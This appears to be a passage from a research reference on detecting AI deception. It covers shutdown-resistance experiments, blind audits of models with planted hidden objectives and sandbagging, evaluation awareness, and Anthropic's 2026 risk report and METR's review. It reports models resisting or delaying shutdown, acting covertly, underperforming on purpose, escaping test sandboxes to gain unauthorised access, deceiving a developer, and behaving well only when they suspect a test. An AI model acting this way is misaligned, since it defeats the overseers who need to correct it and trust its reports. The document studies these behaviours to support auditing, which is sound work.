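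*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by using matched pairs of scenarios. In each pair, an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) faces the same decision, but who stands to lose from it changes. The percentages show how often agents based on 15 models acted against the needs of the person they worked for.

| Decision | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
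| Label transcripts to train a lie detector | It will monitor the agent: 21% | It will monitor another agent or a person: 7% |
| Take a knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's deletion: 24% | The score changes nothing: 5% |
| Delete the agent's own memory | It holds a clinic's only copy of some notes: 54% | It holds no such notes: 10% |
| Choose which services survive a cost cut | An ordinary tool would go: 64% | The agent would go: 51% |

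The first two pairs show that some agents behave differently when their own future is at stake, which the 2025 shutdown experiments could not establish. The last two show that much of the behavior that looks like self-preservation protects something else. The cost-cut pair resembles the dessert comparison, because agents bent the rules at least as often for an ordinary tool as for themselves.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the two motives respond to different changes, which they would have missed had they attributed all the resistance to either survival or task priority. When agents faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which they cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. Telling agents that someone else could do the work roughly halved how often they cited the task but did not change how often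 they cited their own fate.

The same approach could help explain real incidents. In 2026 an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes telling the model that researchers are watching closely, then checking whether it still behaves this way. Outsiders would need OpenAI's cooperation to run the experiment.

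### What 2026 models do

Across all its scenarios, *SurvAIval* found self-preservation in 26% of runs. It was most common in Gemini 3.1 Pro (64%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (61%) and least common in Gemini 4 Argon (4%). These figures cover delay and protest as well as sabotage. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the human in 43% of its cases, which may be sensible. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 55% of its cases.

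In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents obey plain orders to stop. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents doing programming work and let the agents check whether each request carried a trusted operator's digital signature. In 63,000 tests of seven models, agents failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. In those cases, the agents usually refused, postponed the shutdown or carried on working.

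The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent would read. The results for one set of tasks were:

| Model | Ignored a genuine request it could check | Ignored a genuine request it could not check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
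| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An agent that ignores an unverified request may be protecting its user from an attacker. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests when it could not verify them, and none when it could. The five explanations in the matrix do not include doubt about who sent the request, and rating the evidence more carefully would not have revealed the omission.

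However, doubt explains only some of the failures. In tests based on real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Agents often said they wanted to finish their work. These models therefore usually follow written limits, but not always.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate in *SurvAIval* but almost always obeyed a signed order in *ShutdownMod*. *SurvAIval* gave agents a decision about their own future, often with a strong reason to avoid the right choice, while *ShutdownMod* gave them a short command. A developer who knew only one result would badly misjudge the model.

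### When the model recognises the test

Researchers can change any other detail when they rerun an experiment, but the rerun is still an experiment. If a model always recognises this, comparing runs shows only what affects its behaviour under test.

Recognizing a test can make a model look worse than it is. In 33% of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply at once, its reasoning mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When the model had been instructed to allow shutdown, there were fewer such runs, but the possibility came up in 89% of them. One of the Google DeepMind researchers compared this to an escape room where a voice says that taking the key will end the game. A player might well assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key anyway.

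Recognising a test can also make a model look better. A model that secretly aimed to survive would have good reason to accept shutdown in a test, so its clean record would be almost as likely with that aim as without it. More runs help only if the model sometimes fails to recognise the test. If it recognised the test in 95% of runs and resisted in half of the rest, it would resist in about 25 of 1,000 runs, and Google DeepMind would have noticed. But repeated runs of one prompt are nearly identical, so a model that recognises the test in the first run may recognise it in all of them.

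A model can recognise a test and still behave badly. In its reasoning, Kimi K3 described the *SurvAIval* scenarios as a probable test in 95% of the runs examined, yet it still showed self-preservation in 29%. This makes it harder to dismiss the bad results as a product of testing, but gives no assurance about models that do well.

The best remedy so far is to make tests look like ordinary use. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The models gave shutdown tests built from real developers' sessions an average of 0.79, about the same as genuine transcripts (0.81), and gave those built from standard benchmarks about 0.95 or more. Agents failed to stop in only 1.4% of the realistic tests. But the tests covered only goals that users had given the agents, not goals acquired in training, and could not show whether an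 agent would try to prevent anyone from ordering a shutdown.

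## Blind audits of AI models with a planted hidden objective

In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and other people or AI agents investigate the model without knowing what was planted. The organisers can then score the auditors' answers against the training record. The shutdown experiments had no known right answer to check against, so they could not show for certain what any model was aiming at.

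### Audits where something is always hidden

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a language model, which was to write whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers taught the model, partly through invented documents, that reward models have certain flaws, then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and conceal this. The model came to pursue the objective even in ways that the training had never rewarded.

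*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind audit in which three of four teams found the model's hidden objective. Those three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The fourth team probably failed because it lacked this access, but since it was the only team without it, it may just have been less skilled or less lucky.

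AI agents can repeat the same blind audit because they can start afresh each time, whereas people already know the answer after the first. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent given this audit found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the rate to 42%. These rates may be higher than they would be on a new model, because the developers had also used this audit to improve the agents.

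Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat. The best tool, which used another model to write many passages for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

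How a model was trained affected success at least as much as the tool did. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. The rate was only 22.2% for models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger kind. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a tool that raised the share of behaviours found from 42–44% to 83–91%, but that test used only models trained on documents, which are easier to audit.

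### Audits that include innocent models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Using the agent's reports, one experienced human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours.

The agent's overall reports pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but that evidence was lost when it summarised and averaged thousands of results. The human found that evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to evade an audit, and one mentioned its "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic" in its private reasoning.

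*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors did much worse. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. A red team made two models that sandbagged unless the prompt contained a hidden password, and three that did not sandbag. It gave some of the models odd but harmless habits to confuse the auditors. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to study the models, then another 80 in which it could also train them.

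| Model | What it was | Probability of sandbagging, first phase | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent, a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

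The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would have got two and a half right per phase on average. In both phases, the average probability of sandbagging it assigned was higher for the innocent models than for the sandbaggers. The team probably exaggerated some probabilities, because it could win only by assigning at least 90% to every sandbagger, but that does not explain why it was most confident about Yew.

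### How the auditors reasoned

None of these studies appears to have given its auditors ACH or a similar procedure. The auditors' recorded behavior often resembles the habits Heuer described. Anthropic's agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the developers began combining the findings of several agents. At their best, agents used clues to make predictions. One saw signs inside the model that it recommended bottled water too often, then asked the model questions to check.

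Sheshadri and colleagues describe failures in more detail. Agents that could read summaries from Petri, another auditing program, questioned the target about a third as often as agents without the summaries. In half of these runs, the agents used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. Other agents had a tool meant to make the target more honest, but it often made the target confess to faults it did not have. Agents followed these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.

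In some runs, agents had the right evidence but the wrong explanation. Petri's summaries described how one model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but agents took this for sycophancy. Listing sycophancy and growing enthusiasm as separate hypotheses, and asking how each would look over ten messages, could have distinguished them. ACH would have helped less with a model that cheated on programming tests. Agents saw that its internal activity concerned competitive programming but did not think of cheating, so they would not have listed it as a hypothesis.

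The blue team at the UK AI Security Institute looked for evidence against its suspicions. It tested its deception probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, and rightly discarded the one for Oak when it failed. But it also distrusted the probes that correctly pointed to Cedar. The team relied mainly on changing the prompt, expecting sandbaggers to improve more than innocent models. Innocent models often improved just as much, sometimes in response to apparently irrelevant prompts, so the test had little diagnostic value.

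Cedar and Yew show why reading the models' answers was not enough. Yew was a copy of a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, padded with layers that did nothing. Cedar was a much larger model that the red team had trained to imitate Llama 3.1 8B. If the imitation was good, poor answers were about equally likely from either model, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1. The blue team expected a large model to do better and grew suspicious of Yew when it didn't. It needed to consider the hypothesis that Yew was really a small model, but the rules forbade it from trying to work out which models the red team had started from.

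An AI program that analysed Baobab's answers reasoned even more like the believers in the "master plot" around Nosenko. It found some real oddities, including impossible arithmetic. It also flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to half, and suggested that Baobab had chosen the score to seem neither weak nor strong.

The blue team finally exposed Cedar by training it on one correct worked answer, which sharply raised its scores on several tests. This was much stronger evidence because a model that really lacked an ability would seldom gain it from one example. Even so, Baobab improved by 10 percentage points on a science test, so the team remained suspicious of it. The same method would have raised Oak's score on hacking tasks by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time to try it.

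### Whether anything is there

Marks and colleagues included no innocent models, and the AuditBench agents were told to identify a planted behaviour. Auditors in such games only have to work out what is hidden, and they cannot raise a false alarm about an innocent model. In real audits, they must first decide whether anything is hidden.

That is probably harder, but no study appears to have compared the two tasks on the same models. The games run by Marks and by Taylor and colleagues differed in too many other ways for their results to show which is harder. In a practice round, the blue team also examined three innocent models, which had no distracting habits, and it accused none of them. Including innocent models may therefore matter less than whether those models behave oddly, as real models often do.

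In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms with more auditors. Their 25 auditors examined records of research projects instead of models. A human researcher, standing in for a future AI, carried out ten projects honestly and produced twelve sabotaged versions. The auditors knew that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. They had AI assistance and 90 minutes of working time per record, and completed 104 audits.

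The humans gave sabotaged audits a median 54% probability of sabotage and honest ones 40%. In a random pair of one sabotaged and one honest audit, they gave the sabotaged one the higher probability 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That difference could easily be due to chance. The best AI auditors reached 73% to 74% without being able to run experiments, though their lead over the humans was also uncertain.

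If an organisation flagged every record given at least a 54% probability of sabotage, it would catch 51% of the sabotaged records and wrongly flag 31% of the honest ones. The likelihood ratio of a flag is therefore about 1.6. If 1% of projects involved sabotage, a flag would raise the probability of sabotage from 1% to about 1.6%.

Confessions can also mislead. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained ordinary models to imitate the answers of models with a planted secret. The copies confessed more readily than the originals, at an average peak rate of 65% against 22% when asked most directly. To judge how strongly a confession indicates a real secret, the researchers needed a control, so they repeated the test with an original that had no planted secret. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, the copy falsely confessed at most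 1.5% of the time. For the other two, trying to form emotional bonds with users and self-promotion, the rate reached 16.5%, because a model pressed to name a goal often made up one of that kind.

### What counts as strategic deception

A training record shows what the researchers rewarded, but not why the model behaves as it does. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something. They give three reasons why cases are hard to label.

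The behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play misleads its owner, but it may just have learned that whining opens the door, whereas a poker player who bluffs is thinking about what the opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the dog. Cedar may be too, since Taylor and colleagues concede that a model can imitate a weaker one without understanding that it is underperforming.

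The model may also be playing a role. One widely used test casts the model as a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and steady gaze, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written prompts from this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

A model that says something false may believe it. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief, in which case it was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

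They consider five ways around these problems and find a weakness in each:

| Workaround | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose | Researchers still have to establish what it believes and whether it is playing a role |
| Label cases by the model's written reasoning | Deception that the model does not write down gets labelled honest, and future models may write less of it down |
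| Train a known belief or a habit of lying into a model | The model may learn only a reflex, and training it to hide a belief makes it harder to check that it has one |
| Study deception in ordinary use | Behaviour there has more possible causes, and current models may not deceive strategically |
| Develop a detector on simple cases and hope it works on harder ones | Nobody can confirm this without some clear examples of the harder kind |

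These objections weaken claims about intent more than they weaken the audits' scores. The blue team was right that Cedar could do better than it appeared, whether or not Cedar meant to mislead anyone, and a developer needs to know that before relying on a test of dangerous abilities. But catching Cedar is not the same as catching a model that intends to deceive. Shenoy and colleagues avoid the labelling problem because their saboteur was a person who knew their own intentions, though a model might sabotage differently.

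Smith and colleagues still think strategic deception can be identified in principle. They recommend changing what a model is likely to believe and checking whether its behaviour changes to match, much as Google DeepMind did with shutdown. They also favour studying agents, because an agent's actions may contradict what it says.

### From planted to unplanned objectives

Real hidden objectives could be harder to find than planted ones, or easier. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave clear traces inside it, which an objective that developed gradually might not leave. But the red team built Cedar specifically to defeat auditors, and trained it so directly that it didn't need to reason about when to underperform. If a model had to work this out for itself, its plan might appear in its written reasoning.

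Some methods also work on behaviour nobody planted. Anthropic's agents helped find unexpected tendencies in Claude Opus 4, including one to drift into blissful spiritual talk. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried one method on both planted and unplanted behaviours. They trained a small, random part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting a model that already had the behaviour to learn it more easily. This distinguished models with planted behaviours from ordinary ones.

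The method also worked on Qwen3.6, which sometimes claims to have run computer code when it has not. For this behaviour, training 5% of the adjustable settings produced 64% of the effect of training them all. It produced none of the effect for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in Qwen. But the auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour, and Kane and colleagues did not test the method in a realistic audit.

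None of these unplanned behaviours involved a model strategically hiding a goal, and Prasanna and colleagues note that no existing test model reliably uses strategy to evade audits. The successes so far are therefore good evidence that auditors can find odd habits, including some that models have learned to deny, but weak evidence that they could find scheming.

### A trial of ACH

An auditing game could provide a deceptive subject and a known answer, which the experiments on human analysts lacked. The following design would test whether ACH helps.

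The organisers would train 24 new models. Eight would have a hidden objective and be trained to conceal it, eight would have only a harmless oddity such as Baobab's double negatives, and eight would have neither. The objectives should come from several training methods, since AuditBench found large differences between methods. The models must be new because AI auditors, or AI assistants helping human auditors, may have read about published models.

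Auditors would be assigned at random to three groups with equal training time and the same tools:

- One group would work however it liked.
- One would use ACH, with "nothing is hidden" and "harmless oddity" among its hypotheses.
- One would list the same hypotheses and write down what each predicts before testing the model, but would estimate probabilities directly instead of counting minuses.

The design includes the last group because some parts of ACH may be more useful than others. If this group did better than the ACH group, the counting rule would probably be the reason.

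As in the study by Shenoy and colleagues, auditors would record their probabilities and reasons after 30, 60 and 90 minutes. Auditors in that study had to give five possible kinds of sabotage on their form. Here they would also give the best innocent explanation and any test that could have counted against their favourite hypothesis. Graders who did not know each auditor's group would separately score missed objectives, false alarms and the accuracy of the description.

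The organisers could also test how much it helps auditors to know that a model has a hidden objective. Some auditors in each group would receive only models with hidden objectives and be told so, while the rest would receive the full mixture. The organisers could then compare how often each set correctly described the same objectives.

The trial would have to be large. If auditors working in their own way classified 60% of models correctly and ACH raised this to 75%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 150 audits per group, or some 675 hours of auditing across the three groups. The trial would need more audits if each person audited several models, because one person's results tend to be similar. AI agents could run a first version cheaply, since Sheshadri and colleagues ran theirs 16 times on every model with every tool. People would still have to repeat the trial,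 because agents sometimes lose track of a long investigation in ways that people do not.

ACH might well produce more false alarms, because little evidence tends to count against deception hypotheses, while every oddity in a harmless model would count against the hypothesis that nothing is hidden. Audits of the eight models with harmless oddities would show whether this happens.

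## Anthropic's 2026 risk report and METR's review, read through the checklists

A developer judging its own models has to assess them all at once and has no known answer to check against, unlike the organisers of a blind audit, who know what they planted. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded that as of 15 July the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A model is misaligned when it acts on goals its developers did not intend, and scheming is doing so covertly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the conclusion in October and tentatively agreed, but did not think Anthropic's evidence could rule out misalignment.

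### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its conclusion on eight claims, mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Model 2 appears to be the more powerful of the two, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The claims distinguish pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations. The table restates the claims in plainer words. In the right-hand column, this reference adds which part of the motive, opportunity and means (MOM) checklist each claim addresses.

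| Anthropic's claim | Part of MOM |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | Means |
| 2. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about | Motive |
| 3. Severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | Motive |
| 4. Anthropic expects little harm from severe context-dependent misalignment that nobody has noticed | Motive |
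| 5. Safeguards are likely to limit the harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Opportunity |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the harm from unnoticed pervasive misalignment | Opportunity |
| 7. Anthropic has considered the ways harm could come about well enough | None |
| 8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low | The motive of a person, not the model |

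Claim 3 comes closest to the question of scheming, and Anthropic gives four reasons for it. Anthropic considers such misalignment unlikely based on its experience with earlier models and its tests of these models' alignment. It considers the misalignment somewhat unlikely based on its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and thinks these models' training is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.

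None of the four reasons supports "very unlikely" by itself, but together they can, provided they do not all fail for the same reason. The good record of earlier models, however, presumably rests on much the same kind of test as the assessment of the current ones. If models recognise these tests and behave well in them, the first and last reasons are both much weaker.

Anthropic had recently become less confident. In June, the system card for Mythos 5, which describes the model and its safety tests, rated the alignment risk "very low", as Anthropic (2026) confirmed when it corrected a misprint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says the rating later changed to "low" because Anthropic was more uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The August report also lists ways it could be wrong. Models might have stronger covert abilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic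 believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

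METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Some examples withheld from the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

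METR had responded to Anthropic in a similar way before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier risk report on AI models automating research. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that the model could not do the work. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk of this kind, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

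Anthropic and METR can therefore both call the risk "low" and disagree about what would change that judgment. The risk could stay low as the models improve if Anthropic is right about their goals, but it has to be reassessed for each stronger model if METR is right that limited capability is the main reason it is low.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Nobody appears to have published an application of all four deception checklists to an AI developer's models, so the application below is original to this reference. There are precedents for MOM, such as Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which grouped its reasons for reassurance into evidence about the model's capabilities, evidence about the model's goals, and Anthropic's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour.

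METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's announcement, reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, grouped the findings under "means", "motive" and "opportunity". According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR found that the agents plausibly had all three for a minimal rogue deployment (running without permission), but could not have made it very robust. MOM therefore largely restates distinctions that developers and evaluators already use.

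**Means.** METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic is also the one most likely to stop holding. In November METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1, released two months earlier, at tasks whose results can be checked. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that the relevant capabilities were getting harder to measure. These findings don't show that the risk was high by November, but they make July's verdict a poor guide to the risk at that point.

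Evidence about means can also depend on motive, because low scores on ability tests are good evidence of low ability only if the model was trying. A model that deliberately did badly would seem less dangerous than it was, and skilled auditors struggled to identify such models in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game.

**Motive.** Western analysts could infer Saddam's motives from his situation, since he faced sanctions and feared Iran. A model's goals come from its training, and nobody can yet reliably determine them. An analyst using MOM starts with the potential deceiver's goals, but a model's goals are what the analyst is trying to discover.

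One argument for expecting scheming is that almost any goal gives a model some reason to avoid correction. Another is that training might reward models for gaming the tests of alignment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has simply taught models to do this. Goals might also change after training. PulseAugur's *AI risk reports must account for deployment-time misalignment spread* summarises an argument that misalignment could spread while models are in use, which might matter even more than what happens in training.

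On the other side, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) considered the incentives in training and how hard it is to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models for research. If schemers are hard to build on purpose, one seems less likely to appear by accident. The argument is reasonable but limited, because a commercial model goes through far more training than most research models, and an accidental schemer might develop in ways researchers have not tried.

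The known incidents do not clearly support either side. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. This resembles the "task priority" explanation of shutdown resistance. A model with this fault breaks rules to do what someone asked, while a schemer pursues an aim nobody gave it. The first kind can still deceive people. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 deceived a real software developer while trying to complete a test.

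MOM helps with one dispute about these incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that position. The misconfiguration gave the models an opportunity by connecting them to the internet, but it does not explain why they used the connection as they did.

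**Opportunity.** Anthropic considers a catastrophe more likely to start with models used inside the company than with models used by customers. It relies on limits to what models can access and on people and other models to review their work. METR's doubts about the monitoring apply directly to these safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists a lapse from the August report, in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Still, opportunity is the part of MOM that a developer can do most about, because it can restrict a model's access without knowing the model's motives.

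### Past practice

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures provide plenty of material for the past opposition practices (POP) checklist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

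On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and considered them significantly less severe than the earlier incidents.

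Under POP, an analyst checks whether the adversary has a history of deception, but most of this record shows overreach instead. In June, METR (2026) plotted incidents on separate scales for how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how deceptive it was. Openly getting round a restriction is evidence that a model will break rules, but only weak evidence that it has a hidden aim.

It is also unclear which model's record counts. AISI tested seven models, and according to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions outside the permitted scope. Anthropic and AISI later compared Mythos 5 with newer models and found far less of this behaviour in the newer ones. A prediction based on Mythos 5's record would have overestimated the newer models' misconduct in these comparisons.

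A new model is a separate system from its predecessor, but the developer may reuse data, training methods and tests. One model's record is therefore evidence about its successor to the extent that the training stayed the same, and a recurring fault is stronger evidence than a single bad result. Anthropic had described both motivated reasoning and harmful pursuit of narrow tasks in earlier system cards, so these faults probably come from something its training runs have in common.

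The same reasoning applies to good records. Anthropic's first reason for Claim 3 is its experience with earlier models, so it would be inconsistent to count those models' clean results but dismiss their incidents as belonging to a different model. Anthropic did count the incidents, by raising its rating to "low".

As with Iraq, an analyst also has to ask why past misbehaviour might have stopped, and POP does not include that question. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' improvement, while AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Both explanations predict better behaviour in tests, so an analyst cannot use the improvement to choose between them.

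### The model as a source about itself

The first question on the manipulability of sources (MOSES) checklist is whether the potential deceiver could control the source. An AI model often is the source, because developers judge it by its answers, its written reasoning and its reports on its own work. They also increasingly use other copies or versions of the model to check that evidence.

The search for incidents is an example. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed some in which models had internet access. It then searched about 481 million, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The August risk report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

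Using Claude is reasonable, since no team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts. But if Claude had a hidden aim that led it to protect other copies of itself, it would have a reason to overlook evidence against them. It would then be about as likely to approve the transcripts whether or not something was wrong. People can reduce this problem by reading a random sample themselves or by planting known bad transcripts and seeing whether Claude reports them. A specific criticism from Claude would be more useful than its approval, because people could check it.

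Written reasoning has a related weakness as evidence. Mowshowitz's list of lapses in the August report includes training in which Anthropic exposed models' reasoning to pressure from grading. If graders penalise suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to stop writing it down without changing what it does. A misaligned model is then more likely to produce innocent-looking reasoning, which makes such reasoning weaker evidence that a model is aligned.

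Under the last checklist, evaluation of evidence (EVE), the analyst checks whether other sources corroborate the critical evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, so their agreement doesn't independently corroborate the facts about the models. The reviewers were open about this limit and expected different terms in future. AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 is better corroboration, because AISI ran the test itself and used different methods from Anthropic's.

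MOSES also applies to Anthropic. Curveball's motives mattered as much as Saddam's, and Anthropic's matter here because a developer has commercial reasons to find its products safe. By late October 2026 it had filed for a stock-market listing, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It had also published embarrassing incidents and raised its own risk rating, which suggests candour, but an outside reader has little means of checking what it leaves out.

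The checklists add most to the existing reports with these questions about sources. Anthropic and METR discuss many of the same weaknesses, but a reader has to collect them to see how many of the reassuring findings depend on Claude's honesty or on Anthropic's account.

### What a good result is worth when the model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The problem also extends beyond Claude models. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within months from almost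 nothing to near the American level.

An invented example shows how this affects the value of good behaviour as evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming. A model that is not scheming always behaves well in the test. A scheming model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and misbehaves in half of the runs in which it does not.

If the schemer never suspects a test, it behaves well in 50% of runs. One good run then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 for scheming against not scheming. If the schemer suspects a test in 96% of runs, it misbehaves in half of the other 4%, or 2% of all runs, and the ratio rises to 0.98.

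| How often a schemer would suspect a test | Likelihood ratio of one good run | Probability of scheming after one good run | After 100 independent good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.5 | 5.3% | Almost zero |
| 96% of runs | 0.98 | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| Always | 1 | 10% | 10% |

At 96%, a single good run is almost no evidence against scheming, but 100 good runs are still strong evidence. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the few runs in which a schemer would be off its guard, so the analyst needs to know whether such runs exist. A model may suspect a test without writing so, in which case it is also on guard in some of the remaining 4%. Near-identical runs would also not be independent, so 100 of them would be weaker evidence.

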